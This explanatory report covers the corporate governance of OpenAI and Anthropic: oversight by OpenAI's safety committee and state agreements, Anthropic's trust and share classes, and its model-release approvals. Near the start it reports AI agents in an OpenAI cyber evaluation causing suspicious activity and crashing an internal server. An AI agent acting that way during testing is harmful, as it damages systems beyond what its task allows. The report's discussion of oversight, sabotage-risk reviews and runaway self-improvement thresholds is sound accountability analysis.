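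Advocates see the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that OpenAI may already have broken the rule. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, points out that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. This is good evidence of poor judgement but weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule binds directors and engineers appear to have made these decisions. It is not publicly known whether the directors knew about the earlier incidents.

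The SSC's authority is clearer in the agreements than in OpenAI's own documents. Under the agreements, the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow release. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which predates the agreements, does not include this power. Although the agreements let the SSC order a halt, Kolter spoke in 2025 of requesting delays.

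The California memorandum goes further and requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right of approval is stronger than a power to halt, since the company must get approval before it acts. It could also cover training, because the SSC's remit includes developing models as well as deploying them. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which actions need approval, or whether the company may go ahead if the committee doesn't reply.

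As the SSC's chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. He cannot be a PBC director. By one year after the recapitalisation, the Foundation also had to have at least one other director who was not on the PBC's board. Christiano's appointment seems to meet this condition, seven weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone who already sat on the board in 2025, but a regulator would have little reason to insist on that reading. The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the two states.

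In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour it can verify from outside.

The agreements also give the SSC a way to get its own staff. The PBC must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the employees, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore ask for its own analysts if a majority of the Foundation's directors agreed. These analysts would be on loan from the company, though, so they would be less independent than outside hires.

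The Foundation does not seem to have used this right for oversight. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any Foundation staff oversee the company. Inside Philanthropy reported that by mid-2026 the Foundation had a chief financial officer and a director of operations but still no executive director.

OpenAI has also promised both states a majority of independent directors and independent pay and nominating committees. These promises would matter if OpenAI lists its shares, because a controlled company could otherwise do without them. However, the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain objects that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

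### Notice, information and enforcement

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The period starts only when the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general may hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense.

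The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so stopping OpenAI would require persuading it to back down or going to court before the 21 days ran out. OpenAI must also notify California before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but that clause sets no minimum period. A day's notice might be enough, even though much of the agreement depends on the committee.

California also gets meetings twice a year with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee and quarterly with senior people from the PBC. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The memorandum does not expressly let the state inspect models, read test logs or question engineers. Its expert-fee clause covers the transactions that need notice but not safety incidents, when a state office without AI specialists would most need expert help.

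OpenAI and California's attorney general agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the memorandum alone. The memorandum sets no fines, but the attorney general's office can ask a court for civil penalties, as it did in the complaint it filed against the Foundation and the company in November 2026. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and it reserved all its rights, so a serious omission could reopen the whole deal.

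Advocates have no such rights because they are not parties to the memorandum. If they think OpenAI has broken it, they have to convince an attorney general to act.

### Letters and petitions

Advocates first got involved by appealing to the attorneys general. Nonprofit and labour groups petitioned Bonta in the spring of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Former OpenAI employees signed an open letter calling the plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Twelve former employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

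The effect of these campaigns is hard to determine. Jennings had begun her review six months before the spring petitions, and her office credits the attorneys general with OpenAI's change of course. The letters probably made it easier for two elected officials to resist one of the most valuable companies in their states, and former employees could explain what the nonprofit's control had meant in practice. But the advocates' influence depended on reaching officials who could block the deal.

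The advocates got much of what they wanted. Under OpenAI's original plan, the nonprofit would have pursued "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science", with no say over the company. Instead, it kept control, and the attorneys general kept their oversight. In its November update, Not For Private Gain compared the original plan with the outcome and welcomed the clauses that wrote the mission into the PBC's charter and gave it priority over profit on safety issues.

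However, the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. It also ended the mission's priority over profit except in matters of safety and security. In other matters, the PBC's directors now balance interests as those of any other PBC do. The coalition still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is an obvious counterexample, but perhaps doesn't offer much reassurance. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

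Since then the coalition has acted as an unofficial auditor. In September 2026 its lawyers checked 20 commitments against public information. They rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. They rated three as potentially broken, including the mission-only rule and the duty to give the Foundation resources. The eight presumptions may be the most useful result, because they show how little anyone without a state's powers can verify. OpenAI's first annual public report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, was supposed to help outsiders check. The coalition asked OpenAI to include how the SSC has used its powers, what staff it has, and whether its contract with the PBC would survive a stock market listing.

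### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to get a court to undo the structure. He co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, and he now runs a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the court to dismantle the for-profit company.

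On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot (Fortune, 2026).

The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, because the verdict form required them to stop once they found that Musk's claims were filed too late. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He is right that the court did not approve OpenAI's conversion on its merits. The attorneys general are the only officials who have examined the conversion in depth, and they settled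 by negotiation, so no judge has ruled on how far a charity may commercialise its work.

By August, Musk had not filed a formal notice of appeal. He had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case is over, but the court had not granted it. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, Musk and xAI still accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding competitors. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has its own unfair competition claims against Musk and xAI, and the court has appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

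The trial still produced information that the agreements with the states had not. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether the SSC had ever held up a release. In May 2026 he testified that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This suggests the committee does more than approve whatever management brings it. He did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why, and his testimony predates GPT-6 Astra. Because the company agreed each time, the committee has apparently never had to test whether management would obey an order.

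Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That is a fair answer about research, but Taylor leads the board that the two states expect to oversee the company's safety decisions, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that he described the nonprofit as a grantmaker.

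The lawsuit burdened advocates who were not part of it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, while preparing its defence, had a subpoena served on Encode's Nathan Calvin at his home. Calvin is one of the lawyers behind the coalition's September report. A small organisation that has to hire lawyers to answer a subpoena has less time to examine the company's governance documents, and others may decide to stay quiet.

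### The advisory councils

OpenAI has also invited outsiders to advise it. In April 2025, while the dispute over the restructuring was at its height, it named a commission to guide its nonprofit's work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* lists the four advisers:

- Dolores Huerta, the labour and civil rights activist
- Monica Lozano, a former media executive who has led an education foundation
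- Robert Ross, president of the health foundation The California Endowment
- Jack Oliver, a political and financial adviser

Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors of both parties, convened the group. AP News' *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025) described it as a temporary board on philanthropy. Fortune suspected that OpenAI wanted the board to win public support for freeing the business from the nonprofit.

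If the plan was to limit OpenAI's commission to advice on grants, it failed. In its July report, the commission argued that OpenAI's technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that the nonprofit should stay in control, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025). But OpenAI had already announced that the nonprofit would keep control, so the commission was supporting a decision that the attorneys general had largely secured. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI later described its charitable plans as building on the commission's recommendations.

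OpenAI introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its eight members come from psychology, psychiatry and research on how people use computers, and work at institutions such as Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Oxford, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that they advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally on ChatGPT's parental controls. They can improve a product that millions of teenagers use, but the council does not cover the catastrophic risks that the SSC reviews.

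In September 2026, OpenAI added an advisory group of mathematicians after an unreleased model solved more than 100 open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the group will guide how the company reviews and communicates such results. OpenAI does not appear to have promised any of these groups a reply to their advice, or an explanation when it decides against them.

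OpenAI seems to have published neither the members nor the remit of its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council, the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, and wrote that all three held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". That would make the council much more important than the other councils, but the public cannot check whether it has any power to carry out that responsibility.

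## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the founders' share and the board

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a for-profit company in 2021. No charity controls it, so the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI have no similar power over it. In place of a charity, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect four of its seven directors. The founders jointly hold a special share that decides most other shareholder votes, including the elections for the remaining three seats.

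These arrangements now govern a listed company, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic had sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, published the document on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

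### The design of 2023

The Long-Term Benefit Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for an early funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic worked with outside lawyers and with scholars from Yale and Harvard to find weaknesses in the plan. Anthropic announced the trust under its present name in 2023.

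Anthropic wanted to address a gap in ordinary corporate governance. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer, even though it would suffer if a model helped somebody cause a disaster. The public benefit corporation form lets directors take the public into account, but shareholders still elect them. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes on directors and has no interest in the share price.

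That stockholder is a purpose trust under Delaware law. It serves an aim rather than particular beneficiaries, who in an ordinary trust can sue the trustee for wasting the assets. The LTBT's aim is the same as Anthropic's: the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to make the company balance that aim against shareholders' returns and the interests of the people the company affects.

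The trustees' main power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which lets it elect and remove a number of directors. That number grew over time and as Anthropic raised money, and the company promised the trust a majority of the board within four years in any event. Investors from the 2023 funding round onwards got one seat of their own. Anthropic chose a gradual start so it could correct mistakes before the trust controlled the board.

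Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly change the company. This is much weaker than a veto, since trustees who object still have to act through the directors. Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on rare, high-stakes questions. For example, they could make sure that executives have reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by a government, before trying to be first to market.

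### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired the group. The others were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

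Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic did not mention this consultation in its 2023 announcement. The trustees may well need help finding candidates, but consultation also gives management a chance to argue against candidates it doesn't want.

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains, and he is still the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026. The trust is still meant to have five trustees, but it is unclear whether anyone holds the fifth seat. If that seat is empty, the four trustees could tie when voting on a director.

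Shareholders do not choose the trustees, and no outside organisation has the right to appoint one. This protects the trust from investors who want faster growth. It also means that if the trustees drifted towards management's view, they would go on electing people who shared it.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company's capital and governance structure as "novel". The company has five classes of common stock. Economic rights are a shareholder's claims on the company's money, such as dividends.

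| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | None |
| F | The founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
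| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Only Class A shares are for sale to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also sees the New York Times as an influence. Class F differs from the common arrangement at technology companies, in which founders keep control through shares with ten votes each and their control weakens as they sell shares or the company issues new ones.

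The single Class F share has as many votes as it needs to make up 50.1% of the total. If Class A shareholders have 1,000 votes between them, Class F has about 1,004. If Anthropic then issues another 500 Class A shares, Class F goes up to about 1,506. Class F could therefore outvote all Class A shareholders combined, by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that they cannot change the result of a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*).

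The seven founders own the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. Any four of them can therefore control the outcome of every general shareholder matter at a company worth over a trillion dollars.

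Dario Amodei has no more votes in Founder LLC than any of the other six founders, so he and his sister would need two more founders to win a vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. The founders have stayed together for more than five years, which could mean that they would restrain one another calmly, or that they rarely disagree. The number of votes needed falls as founders leave. If two left, three of the remaining five could control the share.

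The founders can also vote their ordinary shares. The amended prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them, including some stock options. That is roughly 13% of the company, so their combined vote on general matters is probably above 55%.

At the offer price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, but a founder who did so would still have about $4 billion. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may be, but unlike the trustees, they have a large personal stake in the share price.

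### The board and the controlled-company exemption

Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on the board, and Daniela chairs it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, names three other directors: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who is the lead independent director; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, who worked in the first Trump White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined the board earlier. If both still serve, the board has seven members.

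The trust elected Kreps in 2024 and Hastings in 2025. Since it fills four of the seven seats, it presumably elected Narasimhan and Liddell too. Razavi took the seat reserved for investors. That seat seems to have disappeared when the company listed, because the prospectus describes only directors elected by the trust and directors elected by general shareholders. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can fill all three shareholder-elected seats by themselves.

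The trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three only if all four agree. The trustees cannot tell a director how to vote. They can only remove and replace her, and the prospectus says they "generally" have this power, which implies that there are exceptions.

Anthropic is a controlled company, so it is exempt from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. Reuters attributes this to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's control of the board. That is slightly odd, because the exemption exists on the grounds that a dominant owner can look after its own interests, and the trust owns nothing.

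Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors. She can help choose candidates for a board that oversees her brother and herself. The damage seems limited, because the trust chooses a majority of the directors whatever the committee recommends. But the founders already have the final say on the other three seats, and a committee of independent directors could have proposed people they had not thought of.

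### Overruling the trust

In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. It also wrote "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains seats. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and thought nobody was likely to get such a design right on the first attempt.

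*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, found that amending the company's charter to modify the trust also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four, and the trustees could replace directors who seemed likely to agree. Under the post's interpretation of the charter, the Class T stock would also remain in existence until the trust itself chose to convert it. Anthropic has since amended and restated its charter, so these terms may have changed.

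*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raises a greater concern about the trust agreement, a separate document with the trust's internal rules. The attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so somebody else needs the right to enforce it. John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the LTBT, wrote with colleagues that the company could do so, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes this as a possible way to subvert the trust, because the people it is supposed to restrain could take the trustees to court. This concern seems fair, although a trust that nobody could enforce would be worse.

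The listing added another way to overrule the trust, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus on his blog, thezvi. He concludes that the founders can do so if employees, who would vote with Class E stock, support them. The prospectus cover is consistent with this, since it gives Class E a vote "only on certain limited matters", but it does not list those matters and refers readers to the description of the capital stock. Until those terms are checked, the override is Mowshowitz's interpretation, though a plausible one.

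The founders' vote alone would probably not be enough under the kind of rule Anthropic described in 2023. Class F guarantees them a bare majority, but even with their Class A shares they would fall short of a threshold such as two-thirds, which would explain why employees matter.

According to Mowshowitz, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most weight to people who have given up money for a cause, which is a reasonable test of motives. But these employees all work for the founders, and only those who own a lot of stock can pledge a lot, so an early engineer could have far more votes than a safety researcher who joined last year.

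OpenAI's employees had this kind of influence in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees have it through a formal vote. That is probably better than a threat to resign, because staff would have time to hear the trustees' reasons and could refuse to help the founders without giving up their jobs.

There is a good argument for having some way to override the trustees. They elect one another and have no money at stake, so without an override, nobody else could correct a serious mistake they made. The difficulty is who holds it. Trustees would most likely use their power against the founders when the founders wanted to go ahead with something dangerous, and the founders would then be the ones trying to overrule them.

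### When the founders' share lapses

Class F lapses once most of the co-founders have gone, and Class E expires with it. The route that Mowshowitz describes would then no longer be available. The trust would still elect most of the directors, and Class A shareholders would choose the rest without a bloc that could always outvote them.

The board would then split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, and shareholders would elect one group each year. Companies once used such staggered boards against hostile takeovers. On a board of seven, with groups of two, two and three, a buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority. While the trust keeps Class T, a buyer of Class A shares could not win a majority, so the staggered terms would matter most if Class T had disappeared too.

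Anthropic has planned for that possibility in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If Class T passed to someone who did not share the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak because a new holder could elect directors who interpret those provisions very differently, and Delaware courts give directors a lot of room in balancing public benefit against profit.

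Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and thinks Class F will outlast the date by which the company itself expects AI to transform the world. If so, the trust will be free of the override only after the decisions it was meant to influence have been made. His prediction seems likely to be right unless several founders leave early, since most of them are mid-career. Anthropic could reply that the founders' commitment to safety is the reason to keep them in charge while those decisions are made.

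### Dismissing the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to work through the board. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would first try to convince the four Class T directors. If one or two refused, the trustees could remove and replace them. The new majority could then vote him out over the objections of the three directors the founders had chosen.

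The founders could respond by appealing to employees, as Altman's supporters did, or by trying to use the override. It is unclear whether a dismissed founder would still count as a "continuing" one with a vote in Founder LLC, but the other six would still have their votes. Even if the trust won the board vote, it might lose control of the company soon afterwards.

In November 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the upheaval at OpenAI could also happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was more convincing then than it is now, because the trust did not yet elect a majority of the board, as it does today. The main safeguards against a sudden dismissal are that two separate bodies would probably have to agree to it and that the trustees do not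 sit on the board.

Investors would have less formal power in such a dispute than TIME feared in 2024, when it asked whether Anthropic could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google. Each owned a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but both hold Class N shares, which carry no votes unless someone outside the holder's group buys them and they convert to Class A.

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but it still helped to reverse the board's decision. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, and that it owes most of this money whether or not it uses the service.

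These contracts also put pressure on directors who are considering a long delay. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing brought in more. It could therefore hold back a model for several months without running out of money, but it could run out during a pause of several years, and the trust's directors would know that when they voted.

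### Disagreement over how strong the trust is

The trust elected its first director in 2024, although the 2021 plan was to do so in 2023, and some critics have called it slow. That complaint is much weaker now because the trust got its majority within the promised four years. A more useful test would be whether the trust has ever used its powers against management's wishes. There is no known case of it removing a director or refusing to re-elect one. The directors may have done well, or the trustees may have been reluctant to interfere, but outsiders cannot tell which without an account of the trustees' work.

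The trust's composition is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz says the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four current trustees cover the last three fields well, but none is a technical AI safety researcher, although Cuéllar has worked on AI policy. The trust lost its most prominent AI safety specialist when Christiano left.

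Good governance has value here, even if his phrase can be read as faint praise. Electing directors mostly takes judgement about people, and a former chair of the Federal Reserve has spent years resisting pressure from politicians and markets. Trustees can ask outside experts about a technical question, but they need to know when to ask. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to do more and more of the work of building its successors, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it cannot. The board's most important decision will probably be whether to allow the next step of that process, and an executive could present that step to a layman as routine engineering. One trustee with Christiano's background would make this much harder.

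Anthropic presents the structure as a way to pursue its mission without the instability that a more abrupt design could bring. It warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, even when that hurts the share price. Mowshowitz is skeptical, and thinks the prospectus downplays both the danger of the company's technology and how much it would sacrifice for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to sound normal, so the prospectus's tone may be a poor guide to how the board would behave. The warning matters more than the tone, because an investor who bought shares after reading it would find it hard to complain later that a delay had cost her money.

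Both sides agree that the trust can change who runs Anthropic over time but cannot stop a particular model by itself. They disagree about what would happen if the trust and the founders wanted different things. On the available evidence, the founders would have the advantage, because they hold half the general vote, three board seats and the loyalty of much of the staff, and because the trustees would probably hesitate to start a fight they might lose. The trust looks strongest when it chooses directors who ask hard questions early enough to prevent such a fight.

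### What remains open to outsiders

Members of the public have no known procedure for petitioning the trustees. An evaluator who thought Anthropic had misread a test could write to them, but they would have no duty to reply. Anthropic has invited people to send it their hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work in addressing them, but those questions go to the company itself, which makes this a poor channel for complaints about the company. It would take very little effort to publish an address for the trust, with a promise to acknowledge serious safety concerns and to report each year how many it received.

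The listing gives outsiders some new openings. Anyone can now buy a Class A share and vote it, and shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to the annual meeting under certain conditions. The founders, with their 50.1%, decide whether such proposals pass, so a proposal is in effect public advice, which management may find embarrassing to ignore. The record elsewhere is discouraging. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted activist shareholders on children's safety for years before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

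A shareholder now needs far less stock to sue Anthropic's directors. Before the listing, the requirement was a 2% stake, which would have been worth about $22 billion at the offer price. It is now $2 million, or about 24,100 shares, which a wealthy donor or a foundation could afford. Winning would be far harder than qualifying to sue, because the MPower ruling left directors so much discretion. But a lawsuit that survived the early stages could force Anthropic to hand over internal documents, as Musk's lawsuit did with OpenAI.

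## Anthropic: how a model is approved for release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of the company's safety framework, have the final say on whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of their decision afterwards. These rules come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and has amended four times since. The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

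### Who approves a Risk Report

The central document under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the Risk Report, in which the company assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic's own experts write the draft and ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. CEO Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

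Afterwards they send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the trust. Including the feedback lets directors see which objections staff raised as well as what management concluded.

| Matter | Management | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | CEO and RSO approve | Told afterwards | Told afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models | CEO and RSO approve | Must approve | Must approve |
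| Choice of outside reviewer | Selects | Consulted | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | CEO and RSO propose | Approves | Consulted |

The RSO has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and decides what the policy means when it is unclear. But Anthropic does not explain what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree, or who can dismiss the RSO. If both must agree, the RSO has a veto, but it would be a weak one if the chief executive could appoint someone else.

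The policy does not name the RSO. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, took the job in 2024. If he still has it, both people who approve a Risk Report have votes in Founder LLC, through which the founders control most shareholder decisions. Kaplan would be harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but he has a fortune in Anthropic shares.

Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so many models reach customers between them. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For a model that only staff use, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also reassess whether its decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

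An internal model could therefore be in use for weeks before the public reads anything about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment, so management does not wait for the next report. The policy does not require the board or the trust to approve that step.

### When the trust can refuse

Anthropic might conclude that AI across the industry has become very dangerous but still want to proceed because its own models add little to the danger. It calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. If the reasoning plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

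This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a model, since their usual role is to choose directors. It may be hard to use. Anthropic has not specified who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, and the RSO interprets the policy, so management could probably avoid the vote by relying on other arguments. The trustees might also receive a Risk Report months after customers had started using the model. This power exists only in the policy, which the board can change after consulting the trust, whereas the trust's power to elect directors comes from its special shares.

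### Outside review

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that its readers could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted.

A model meets the first condition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled pace.

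In July, Anthropic added that a steady overall pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. That makes sense for detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, but it seems a poor trigger for outside review, which would be more useful before that point.

The trust offers a more practical route. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, in public or in private. Anthropic picks the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

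Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They cannot reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Since July the company has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, so perhaps no single outsider will read all of it.

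Amodei and the RSO approve the report before the outside reviewers start reading it, and the policy does not require them to reconsider if the review is adverse. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust begin theirs. That would help a lot, since directors could then use an independent opinion to question management.

A different outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It does not assess whether the resulting decisions were good.

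Employees provide another check, because they can object if the public version of a Risk Report hides too much. Until July, Anthropic promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that text to at least 200 people and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi, citing the prospectus, so 200 is less than 4% of staff. Anthropic says a growing company needs to restrict its most sensitive information. That is fair, but fewer people can now notice a misleading omission.

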